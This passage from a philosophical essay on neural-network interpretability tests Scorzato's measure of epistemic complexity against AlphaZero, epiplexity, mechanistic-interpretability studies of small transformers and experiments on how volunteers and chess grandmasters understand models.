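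Anyone is unlikely to prove that Pythia has no much shorter description. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that every formal system has a limit such that it cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it, although the complexity of nearly all strings does. Finzi and colleagues estimate that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. If the theorem also applies to Scorzato's measure, the only support for his claim that networks are far more complex than theories can be that nobody has found a shorter description of the networks.

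### AlphaZero's short recipe

The program AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself. As Finzi and colleagues note, it used no human games, only the rules of chess and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe. Yet the resulting network has megabytes of information in its weights. Describing Pythia by its code, data and seed was hopeless because of the data, but AlphaZero has no outside data to include.

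Suppose that the rules, the network's design, the search through possible moves and the training procedure fit into 2,000 lines of 40 characters. With the seed, the program is about 80,000 characters long. Anyone who ran it would obtain the weights, and could then work out every move AlphaZero would choose. Scorzato's definition therefore implies, though he does not draw this conclusion himself, that AlphaZero's epistemic complexity is at most 80,000 characters. That is eight times the top of his range for traditional models and a ten-thousandth of the length of Pythia's weights. In his sense, AlphaZero would be almost as interpretable as a scientific theory. Strong players have learned from AlphaZero's games, but nobody can tell from those 2,000 lines why it gives up a bishop on move 20.

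His condition on measurement does not rule out this description. He rejected the one-parameter image classifier because an invisible change in a photograph could change its output. The recipe for AlphaZero introduces no new quantity that is sensitive in this way, because it refers only to which piece stands on which square, and anyone can check that exactly.

Scorzato could reply that the seed does not reproduce AlphaZero. Computers round their sums, so the result can depend on the order of the terms. In the usual double-precision arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) - 10^16 gives 0, but (10^16 - 10^16) + 1 gives 1. When many processors work together, the order of the sums can vary between runs, and so can the order in which finished games reach the training program. A complete description would then have to record the order of all these events, and might be longer than the weights. This may well be true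 of the original AlphaZero. But an engineer could fix the order and train a similar network, though more slowly, and that network would have a short description and be just as opaque.

Scorzato could also accept the result. This would be consistent, since he already counts only the equations behind a long simulation, and AlphaZero's training is also a long computation from a short beginning. But it would separate epistemic complexity from the black-box problem. AlphaZero's owner has a short and complete list of assumptions and still does not know which features of a position matter for a move. If a network with a short description can be a black box, its opacity would come from the computation between the recipe and the move, not from the length of the description. Scorzato does not show that this kind of difficulty is the same for every reader.

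An even shorter program could play chess perfectly, with no network or training, by trying every possible continuation of the game to the end and picking the best move. Since it is simpler and more accurate than AlphaZero, it ought to make AlphaZero obsolete by Scorzato's rule of choice. But chess has more than 10^40 possible positions, and no computer could finish the search. Scorzato can exclude this program because his definition covers only the assumptions needed to derive a model's "available results", and a search that can't be finished makes no results available. He can't exclude AlphaZero's recipe in the same way, since somebody has already run it. But the phrase "available results" does let computing time into his definition, and he might reply by giving it a larger role.

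### Counting the computing time

In the 1980s, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring an object's logical depth, which is roughly the time that its shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it. AlphaZero's weights have a short program that runs for a very long time, so they are simple but deep. A file of random digits is the opposite, because its shortest program is long but finishes quickly. Scorzato could keep his measure and report depth alongside it. But a forecast of the planets' positions in a million years is also deep, and he does not think this makes Newton's theory harder to interpret.

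Finzi and colleagues instead put a limit on the time. They call their measure epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", but it is not the same as Scorzato's. His measure belongs to a model, and theirs belongs to a body of data X and an observer who can afford T steps of computation. Among all programs P that assign probabilities to the possible data within T steps, they look for the one that minimises

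|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using that program. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, the structure that the observer can find in the data, and the second is everything that still looks random to that observer.

Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of black or white cells that changes in steps, and a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of colours, so eight bits are enough to state any such rule, and there are 256 rules. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour, so 48 steps only shift the row, and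 the models learned this quickly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving with longer training and learned a good deal of structure.

All three rules have the same length, so an observer who knows any one of them has equally short assumptions in Scorzato's sense. The rules differ in what an observer who cannot apply them 48 times still has to learn. AlphaZero resembles rule 54. An observer with enough time to repeat the training needs only the recipe, while one with less time has to store the weights.

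Training a model can take far more computation than applying it to one token. Finzi and colleagues use the approximation that training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations, and applying it to one token takes 2N. For Pythia, this gives about 7 × 10^20 operations for training and 820 million for one token. A person doing one operation per second would need 26 years to process a single token and 23 trillion years to train the model.

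A time limit between these extremes would rule out the recipe, so Scorzato would have to count AlphaZero's weights, but such a limit would be hard to set. Finzi and colleagues put AlphaZero's training at thousands of hours on Google's specialised processors, and some physics simulations take at least as much computing. A limit that ruled out the recipe would also rule out those simulations, and Scorzato would then have to count their stored results as assumptions of the theory.

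Epiplexity also depends on the observer, which Finzi and colleagues regard as essential. It depends on the observer's computing power, not education, so a physicist and a schoolchild with the same computer would get the same value. Still, if Scorzato adopted it, complexity would no longer be a property of the model alone. It would also depend on how the data are written down. When Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, the models learned more structure if the final position came before the moves than if it came after them, provided that they had enough computing time. The final position can be worked out from the moves by following the rules, but recovering the moves from the final position is much harder. Scorzato takes the shortest of all equivalent formulations so that such choices make no difference.

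### Do networks favour simple functions?

Some researchers object that a network's size is a poor guide to the complexity of what it does. A large network can compute extremely irregular functions, but they argue that it is strongly biased toward simple ones and that training tends to find a simple function that fits the data.

A single unit is enough to show such a preference for simple functions. Suppose it has seven inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the sum is above zero and "no" otherwise. One very simple function is to answer "no" to all 128 possible inputs. If each weight is independently as likely to be positive as negative, the unit computes this function with probability 1/128, because this happens exactly when all seven weights are negative. The input of seven zeros always gives "no", but if coin tosses decided the other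 127 answers, the chance of getting "no" every time would be one in 2^127, or about one in 10^38.

The objection concerns the complexity of the function a network computes, while Scorzato's figure of a billion characters is the length of one way of writing the network down. The function's complexity still matters to his measure, which takes the shortest equivalent formulation. At four digits each, the seven weights take 28 digits, but if they are all negative, "always no" describes the same function in nine characters. If the function computed by a large network had a similarly short statement in measurable terms, that statement would determine its epistemic complexity, and the billion weights would be irrelevant. A preference for simple functions is therefore a reason to think the true value is below a billion, perhaps far below.

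A preference for simple functions does not determine how short the learned function's description will be. A function may be simple compared with the others that fit the data and still take millions of characters to write down, and the simplest function that recognises cats may be one of these. The preference also does not provide the description, so until someone finds it, a reader has only the weights to work with.

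The retrained networks also show that any preference for simplicity leaves many possible functions, and the seed determines which one a network learns. If training always found the single simplest function that fits the data, every seed would lead to the same function. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, two ResNet-50 networks with different seeds gave different answers, on average, to 16% of the ordinary test photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet. For a larger network the figures were 6% and 25%, although all its versions shared the first and longest stage of training and differed only in the second.

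## A small network that researchers managed to explain

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a short description of what one trained network does. The network is a small transformer that adds numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any sum of 113 or more, so 100 + 30 gives 17. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers try to translate a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow.

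There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It has one attention layer, which combines information from different places in the input, and one layer of 512 simple units. Based on its dimensions, it has about 227,000 weights. The network memorised its training sums within about 1,400 passes through them but kept failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes, it suddenly learned to do those too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

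The finished network makes no mistakes. Its average loss on the roughly 8,900 sums not in its training data was 2.4 × 10^-7. The loss for one sum is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. If the network got a sum wrong, p would be at most 1/2 and the loss at least 0.69. A single mistake would therefore raise the average to almost 8 × 10^-5, over 300 times the reported value.

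### Addition on a circle

The network places each number n on a circle at the angle w·n, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. With k = 1, the circle is the face of the 113-hour clock. The network uses five circles at once, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and Nanda and colleagues call these values its key frequencies. On each circle, it represents a number by the cosine and sine of its angle. To add a and b, it adds their angles, using two formulas from school trigonometry:

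cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The attention layer and the 512 units carry out these multiplications approximately. The last weights then compare the result with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This value is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network adds up the values from the five circles, giving each circle its own weight, and outputs the c with the highest total.

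One example is 100 + 30 on the circle with k = 14, where each step of 1 is a turn of about 44.6°. Not counting whole turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 30 is at 258.1°. The cosine and sine are −0.77 and 0.64 for 100, and −0.21 and −0.98 for 30. The first formula gives the cosine of the sum as (−0.77)(−0.21) − (0.64)(−0.98) = 0.79. The second gives the sine as (0.64)(−0.21) + (−0.77)(−0.98) = 0.62. The angle with these values is about 38.2°, which is where 17 lies on this circle.

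One circle would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The wrong answer 25 is eight steps of 44.6° from 17, which is almost a full turn, so it scores 0.998 on this circle, while 17 scores 1. On the circle with k = 35, however, 25 scores −0.990. If all five circles counted equally, the total would be 5 for 17 and about 1.4 for 25.

### Removing parts of the network

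Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. They first fitted the network's scores for all possible answers with a sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency. The fit explained 95% of the variance in the scores. The remaining 5% means that the formula's errors are typically 22% as large as the spread of the scores (the square root of 0.05 is 0.22). But the part of the scores that the formula leaves out does not help the network. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss fell to about a fifth of its original value.

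They then looked at the 512 units. For 433 of them, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the unit's activity. Replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. The other 79 units, about 15%, had no formula that fitted as well.

A formula can fit a network's output without describing how the network produces it, so the removal tests are stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores clearly increased the loss, while removing all the other frequencies together lowered the loss by 70%. The researchers also blocked the ten signals from the 512 units that are used to compute the final scores, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

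Four more networks of the same design, trained from other seeds, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, which varied by seed. Here the seed affects how a network computes its answers, but all successfully trained networks give the same answers.

### How long the explanation is

The formula for the scores, including its five frequencies and five strengths, takes fewer than 100 characters. Writing out the weights at four digits each takes about 900,000 digits, roughly 9,000 times the length of the formula.

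The formula "c = a + b mod 113" gives all of the network's answers without the cosines. It would be enough for Scorzato, who does not ask readers to follow a model's internal mechanism. Anyone could have found it without looking inside the network, by running it on all 12,769 sums and noticing the pattern. Even a table of the answers, at three digits each, would take only about 38,000 digits, far fewer than the weights would.

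The probabilities that the network assigns to its answers are harder to describe, because they depend on the scores, which the five cosines reproduce only roughly. If these probabilities count among the model's predictions, the short formula is an equivalent formulation only for someone who accepts low precision. As far as anyone knows, calculating them exactly still requires the weights.

### The clock and the pizza

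Other networks add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many transformers to add modulo 59. They call the method above the Clock. When they replaced the attention layer with a fixed one that treats all inputs alike, the network could no longer easily multiply and used a method they call the Pizza, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

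On a 12-hour clock, for example, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The point halfway between 10 and 6 lies in the direction of 8, opposite 2. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their halfway points lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line the halfway point is on.

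The method fails for numbers that are opposite each other on the clock, because the point halfway between them is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The network makes up for this by using several circles on which different pairs are opposite. It got 32.8% of the sums right with only one of its circles and 100% with all six.

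On each circle, the Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is small when a and b are nearly opposite. For the three main circles of this network, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores. The Clock formula explained about 75%, even though it is the wrong explanation for this network. A good fit alone is weak evidence that an explanation is right, so the removal tests on the earlier network are more important.

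Many networks fit neither account. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, which varied in width and strength of attention, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. With two, three and four layers, the figures were 10%, 12% and 6%. Zhong and colleagues used a strict test for circles, so some of the others may have come close. But some clearly arranged the numbers differently, such as along a line, and the researchers left these for later study. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for this task.

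If only the answers count, all these networks are a single model in Scorzato's sense, because they all give the same sums. But the differences matter for predicting how confident a network will be or what will happen if part of it is damaged.

### Testing an explanation with a proof

The tests so far measure how well an explanation works on average. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation more strictly, by how short a proof of the network's accuracy it makes possible. They trained 151 small transformers, each with 8,320 weights and a different seed, on a different task, picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks solve it by giving more attention to larger numbers, so that 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 49, and then copying the numbers they attend to.

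Running a network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, proves its accuracy without any explanation of how it works. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average.

A second proof uses only part of the explanation. Because attention forms a weighted average, a network that is right whenever the smaller numbers are identical is also right when they differ, so only inputs with at most three different numbers need to be checked. This proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

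A third proof uses the whole explanation. It treats attention as depending almost entirely on the size of a number, and assumes the worst case for whatever this leaves out. The proof takes about 2 million operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

The explanation thus leaves almost 30% of the inputs without a guarantee. The networks get nearly all of these right, but the proof cannot show it. Gross and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to small irregularities in the weights that look like noise. These mostly cancel out in practice, but unless someone can explain why, a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up. The researchers suspect that often no short explanation exists.

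*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a way to judge both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, and notes a trade-off between the two. This resembles Scorzato's rule of choice, but the kind of simplicity is different. A shorter proof saves computing time but does not necessarily shorten the statement of the model. By the researchers' count, the third proof still requires reading roughly 8,000 quantities off the network, about as many as the network has weights.

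The rule "give the largest number" is very short, but it does not describe these networks exactly either. At 99.92% accuracy, a network gives about 13,400 wrong answers. Listing them, with eight digits for each input and two for the network's answer, would take about 134,000 digits, while the weights take about 33,000. Unless the mistakes follow some pattern, the weights are a shorter exact description than the rule plus its exceptions, even though the network's task is known.

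### The shortest possible statement and the shortest known one

Scorzato defines epistemic complexity by the shortest possible statement of a model, but readers can use only the shortest statement that somebody has found. Suppose someone receives the file of the adding network without being told its purpose. At first, the shortest statement she has is the list of weights. Once she notices the pattern in the answers, she can state the model in a single line, although its epistemic complexity has not changed.

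Multiplication modulo 113 was a real case of this. Earlier studies had found that networks trained to multiply seemed to use all frequencies instead of a few, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was an artefact of the analysis. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so one can multiply these numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴, and 7 is the remainder when 3⁸ is divided by 113. Their product, 567, leaves a remainder of 2, as does 3¹². When the researchers analysed the network in terms of these exponents, a few frequencies were again enough, and its method turned out to be much the same as for addition.

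In 2026, researchers who knew some number theory found a shorter statement of the network. The network itself became no simpler, and the shortest possible statement of it did not change. People without the researchers' skill can now read the result too. Humphreys treats opacity as relative to a person and a time. Here the time matters more, because the length of the shortest known statement depends less on the individual reader than on what research has achieved so far.

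In practice, the shortest known statement limits interpretability, because nobody can read a shorter one until it is found. Research can't shorten it beyond the shortest possible statement, and Scorzato is right that this minimum is the same for everyone. But a reader with a billion weights in front of her can't tell whether she lacks a short statement because none exists or because nobody has found it.

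No general method can tell them apart. Suppose a program of 1,000 characters could calculate the length of the shortest description of any text. A slightly longer program could then use it to go through all possible texts in order and print the first one whose shortest description has more than a million characters. But that program would itself describe the text in only a little over 1,000 characters, which is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

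Scorzato concludes that the complexity of a real model, like most scientific quantities, can only be estimated approximately. But complexity is harder to estimate than a quantity like length. Measurements of a length can err in either direction, and repeating them narrows the range. An estimate of complexity based on a known statement can only err by being too high, and we can't tell how much too high from years of failing to find a shorter statement.

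For the adding network, an estimate based on the list of weights was too high by a factor of about 9,000 if we accept the rough formula for the scores, and by more if we want only the answers. Scorzato puts the gap between the longest traditional models and a network with a billion parameters at a factor of 100,000, which an error of the same size would reduce to about 11. We can't infer that such an error is likely for an image classifier or a chatbot, because researchers chose modular addition knowing a short rule for it, just as they knew the law of gravitation before they recovered it by symbolic regression.

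Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, whereas a physical theory may not match the objects it describes. He therefore attributes the limits on predicting networks to how hard they are to understand, rather than to any mismatch between theory and reality.

### Larger networks

The evidence from small networks is not encouraging for explaining large ones. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that larger models use more and larger circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, transformers with more than one layer were much less likely to use the circular methods that people understand. Gross and colleagues could feasibly check every input only for sets of up to four numbers, because each additional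 number multiplies the cases by 64. Their shorter proofs avoid this growth, but the unexplained noise may accumulate from layer to layer.

AI companies have since tried two ways around these difficulties in language models. In November 2025, OpenAI presented weight-sparse transformers, small language models trained with most of their weights held at zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. For a narrow task, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the matching mark, the researchers could remove everything the task did not need and understand what was left. In Anthropic's circuit tracing, also from 2025, researchers train a more readable substitute for some parts of an existing language model, then trace how the substitute arrives at the next word for a single prompt.

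Both methods explain much less than the whole model. A weight-sparse transformer is a new network built to be readable, so understanding it does not explain the networks already in use. Each circuit also covers only one task. In circuit tracing, the substitute only approximates the original model, and researchers add the difference back as an unexplained error. Anthropic has acknowledged that even for short, simple prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

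These explanations can still answer a question about a particular output, as the number of legs did for the picture of the spider, but Scorzato asks for the causes of everything a model might predict. To provide these, researchers would have to combine the explanations for all tasks and prompts and add every unexplained error, and nobody has shown that the result would be shorter than the list of weights.

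## What expertise changes: volunteers and chess grandmasters

Research can shorten the known statement of a network, as number theory did for multiplication modulo 113. But at any given moment, the statement is the same for everyone, whatever their training. If Scorzato is right, their training makes no difference to how interpretable the model is. Several philosophers who write about black boxes hold almost the opposite view, that how opaque a system is depends on who is trying to understand it.

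### Opaque to whom?

Humphreys (2009) holds in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that a process is opaque only relative to a person and a time. The elements of the process that are epistemically relevant can also vary. One reader of a mathematical proof may need a certain step to see why the theorem holds, while another finds that step trivial and could do without it.

Humphreys also has a stronger notion, in which a process is essentially opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. His main example is computer simulation, where the steps are too fast and too many for any person or group to check them all. He adds that this opacity would disappear if mathematicians found a formula that gave the result directly.

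Essential opacity comes closest to what Scorzato has in mind because it applies to all humans, but it concerns the steps of a computation, not the assumptions behind them. The assumptions behind a simulation of the planets, for example, fit on a page. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) applies Humphreys's definition to neural networks, which have too many weights for anyone to follow their training or work out which patterns the finished model uses. In this case, people can't follow the steps or identify the assumptions.

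In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) concludes from Humphreys's definition that no system is opaque in itself. His example is a bank that uses a program to assess loans. The clerk who enters an applicant's data needs to know what the program expects in each field and which output to pass on, while the engineer who maintains the program needs to know what happens between input and output. Even the engineer may need to know something other than the weights, since networks often represent features of the data in ways that do not correspond to individual weights.

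Zednik also interprets essential opacity more loosely than Humphreys's wording suggests. He takes "impossible" to mean impossible with the time, money and computing power someone has. On this reading, a system could be essentially opaque to a small hospital but not to a large laboratory, and better tools would reduce essential opacity for both.

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, contrasts users of machine learning with students of a science. A physics student can train until she masters the best explanations in her field, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer who uses a black box to learn as much about it as a computer scientist knows. Páez therefore wants researchers to start from what particular users know and care about, and complains that many build explanations for themselves instead.

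*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) reports Cynthia Rudin's distinction between two kinds of black box. Some systems are kept secret by their owners, though their makers may understand them well, and others are too complex for any human to understand. Scorzato is interested only in the second kind. He looks for the complexity "that no human can reduce", and contrasts this with approaches that use a subjective notion of simplicity. He does not regard interpretability as a convenience for lay users, because the experts who assess a model's reliability have to review its assumptions.

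### Whether skill drops out by definition

Skill plays no part in Scorzato's account because he translates Miller's definition, which refers to human understanding, into a measure of text length. One can object that the independence from skill then follows from his definition and is not evidence about people.

The best reply is that the amount there is to grasp stays the same, even though readers may differ in how much of it they grasp. A 30-kilogram suitcase feels heavier to a child than to a weightlifter, but its weight is the same, and an airline has good reasons to limit weight instead of effort.

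Beisbart and Räz (2022) support a version of this reply in *Philosophy of science at sea*. They think interpretability has several aspects, which audiences weigh differently because they ask different questions. But they argue that whether an explanation deals properly with a particular aspect is an objective matter. The length of a model's assumptions could be one such aspect, which would justify measuring it but not treating it as the whole of interpretability.

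Theories of explanation divide along the same line. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes non-pragmatic theories, which count an explanation as the correct answer to a question even if the person who asked cannot follow it, from pragmatic theories, which require a good answer for a particular audience. Scorzato's full list of assumptions is an explanation in the non-pragmatic sense. The 2018 paper prefers pragmatic theories for AI because the goal is for users to understand, but it says such a theory must somehow avoid becoming merely subjective.

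The comparison with the suitcase is not quite fair to expertise, though. A weightlifter does not make the suitcase lighter, but a physicist who already knows the background science really does have less left to learn. Information theory has a way to express this, called conditional complexity. Scorzato does not use it, but it suits his measure. Let K be everything that a reader already knows, and let C(M | K) be the length of the shortest statement of the model M for that reader. Then

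C(M) ≤ C(K) + C(M | K).

Expertise can save a reader at most the length of what she already knows. If we write down everything she knows, and then everything she still needs to know, we have a complete statement of the model, which can't be shorter than the shortest such statement. So C(M | K) is at least C(M) − C(K).

An expert may already know nearly everything in the statement of a traditional model, because most of it is background science. But if a network's shortest statement is a billion characters long, an expert who knows by heart a hundred textbooks of a million characters each still has at least 900 million characters to learn. She has more to learn if any sentence in her textbooks tells her nothing about this network.

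If we apply Scorzato's claim to what a reader still has to learn, it is therefore wrong for short models and nearly right for very long ones. But nobody knows whether a network's shortest statement is nearly as long as its list of weights, and experts are the people most likely to find a shorter one. The argument is also weaker where expertise consists of skills that nobody can write down, such as recognising a face or judging a chess position at a glance. If C(K) is the length of a complete description of such a skill, it may be enormous, and it then puts only a weak limit on how much the skill can reduce what the reader has to learn.

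### Volunteers and apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on how well people understand a model. The 3,800 participants were non-expert volunteers in the United States, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. They used a linear regression to help them estimate the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York.

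In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Everyone saw eight features of each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. One group had no model. The other four each had a model that used either all eight features or only the floor area and the number of bathrooms, with its coefficients either shown or hidden.

The researchers built the two versions of the model to be almost equally accurate and to give the same rounded price for every ordinary apartment in the experiment. Any difference between the four groups on these apartments therefore came from how the model appeared on the screen.

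After practicing on ten apartments, each person saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, even compared with those who saw none.

This part of the experiment measures how well people understood the model as a whole, or at least a sample of it, since they had to predict what it would do with apartments they had not seen before. The results fit badly with a measure based on length. Each model also has a constant, so one consists of three numbers and the other of nine. The six additional numbers take up a few dozen characters, which is very little on a scale where scientific theories reach 10,000. Yet the group given the three-number model made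 the best predictions, and the group given the nine-number model made the worst.

Scorzato could answer that his measure is meant for much larger differences and that the volunteers had little time to study. Both points are reasonable, but they also mean that his measure does not predict how well ordinary users will do with a given short model.

Hiding a model's coefficients does not change its interpretability by Scorzato's measure. By that measure, a regression with three secret coefficients is as interpretable as one that displays the same three. Rudin distinguishes this kind of secrecy from complexity. It matters a great deal to users, but counting the model's assumptions does not reveal it.

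In the same experiment, people who had a model estimated ordinary prices better than people without one, but on average they would have done even better by copying its predictions. Seeing how the model worked did not make people follow it more closely. The group that saw the two coefficients strayed from their model's predictions as much as the group that had the eight-feature model as a black box, although the first group said they were slightly more confident in their model.

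The last two apartments tested whether people would correct the model's mistakes. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. The two-feature model priced one of these apartments, an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. A sensible person would lower that price, but people who could see the coefficients lowered it less than people who could not.

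Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused the first group, and got the same result. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard of the model, and this time those who saw the coefficients were no worse than the others at correcting the model's mistakes. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartments, so they gave 800 people the two-feature model and warned half of them when an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Among those who were warned, seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

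These results fit the researchers' explanation, but also others. The model in the last experiment had only two coefficients and a constant, which seems too simple to overwhelm people. They may have trusted the price more because they could see how the model calculated it. A warning to consider the unusual layout would help whether the problem was misplaced trust or distraction.

Noticing a trap takes knowledge of apartments more than knowledge of the model. An estate agent with no idea how the model works might see at once that nobody pays so much for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment, while a volunteer might calculate the model's price correctly and not ask whether it makes sense.

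The researchers read the same coefficients with more expertise than the volunteers. They could easily see that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and they used this to design the traps. They say such weaknesses would have been harder to find in a black box. This is not a fair comparison between experts and novices, since the researchers were looking for faults and had as much time as they liked. But it shows that a skilled reader can use a short statement of a model, here a few numbers, to work out how it will fail on made-up apartments.

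Practice helped the volunteers too. In a pilot study for the third experiment, people estimated each apartment's price before they saw the model's prediction. Those who had seen the model's two coefficients on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to its predictions than the other groups did. They had apparently begun to price bathrooms and floor area the way the model did.

Professional training does not guarantee that people read explanations correctly. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists who used popular tools for interpreting models often trusted the tools too much or misused them. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. The study did not test whether the data scientists understood all of a model's assumptions.

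### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Chess allows a test with much more skilled experts and a much more complex model, AlphaZero. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether top players could learn something from AlphaZero that people did not already know.

They first had to find something to teach. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which must be useful for some task and contain nothing irrelevant. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, that is, to a list v of numbers, one for each unit in a layer. For each concept, a program looks for the list that minimises

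|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

while still satisfying a set of conditions that express the concept. Minimising this sum pushes most of the numbers to zero, so only the units that matter remain. Some concepts concern a single position. Others concern a plan that unfolds over several moves, and for those the conditions also draw on AlphaZero's search.

Schut and colleagues then discarded most of the concepts they found. They kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human games, and if another AI system that lacked the concept could learn it and benefit from it. For each remaining concept, they selected chess positions in which it determines the best move.

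In one of these positions, White has an obvious attacking move on the kingside, capturing a pawn or piece with a rook, and most players would choose it. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. According to the researchers, only this plan keeps White's advantage.

Four of the world's best grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to solve positions of this kind, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples, and then tried again. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the examples. Their comments suggested that they understood its plans rather than just remembering the moves. Schut and colleagues think that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, and that AlphaZero combines ideas more freely because it never acquired these habits.

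The study tested only four players. It compared each player with their own earlier performance, so some of the improvement may come from practice with unusual puzzles or from learning to expect a surprising move. But the players had spent their lives solving chess puzzles, so general practice is unlikely to explain much.

The study depended on the players' skill. Schut and colleagues say that conveying knowledge found only in a machine might require a new language, and that they avoided this problem by relying on the champions' ability to generalise from patterns. They also suggest that the new concepts lay just beyond what these players could have found alone. Amateurs would probably have learned much less from the same positions, but the study did not include any.

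The grandmasters understood more than a single decision but less than the whole model. They could apply an idea to new positions, but a handful of ideas does not determine what AlphaZero will play in every position, and the researchers never claimed that it would. The list v also does not shorten AlphaZero's description, because its numbers have no meaning without the network whose units they refer to.

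By Scorzato's definition, an engineer who has the short recipe for training AlphaZero has the complete causes of every move it makes, while a grandmaster has hardly any of them. Yet if both looked at a new position without a computer, the grandmaster would be much more likely to guess AlphaZero's move. His skill gives him a practical grasp of the model that a complete list of assumptions does not provide.

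The grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero that most people could not have learned, even though it remained a black box to everyone involved. This counts against the claim that a black box limits all readers equally. It does not refute Scorzato, who made a weaker claim and never said that someone who reads the assumptions could predict the results unaided.

### Questions that are hard for any reader

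The grandmaster has an advantage over the engineer because someone can know a model's assumptions without having worked out what follows from them. Some of those consequences may be impossible to work out, for machines as well as for people. Computer scientists have proved that certain questions about neural networks are as hard as the hardest problems in a very large class, and most believe that no fast general method can solve such problems.

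Suppose a bank's program uses 100 facts about a loan applicant, each either true or false. An applicant who has been refused wants to know the smallest number of these facts that would have to be different for the program to accept her.

If the program is a linear model, the question is easy. Each fact raises or lowers a score by a fixed amount, and the program accepts everyone whose score is above zero. Suppose the applicant's score is −5. Changing one fact would add 3 points, changing another would add 2.5, and changing any other would add at most 1. She starts with the most valuable change, which brings her score to −2, and then makes the next, which brings it to 0.5. So she needs two changes. Even with 100 facts, this takes a few minutes by hand.

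Now suppose that the program is a small neural network. Each unit in its first layer checks one rule, such as "the applicant has a job, or owns a house, or has no debts". The unit adds 1 for each true condition and sends a signal if the total is above 1/2. The last unit counts the signals and accepts the applicant exactly when every first-layer unit has sent one, which means that the applicant satisfies all the rules.

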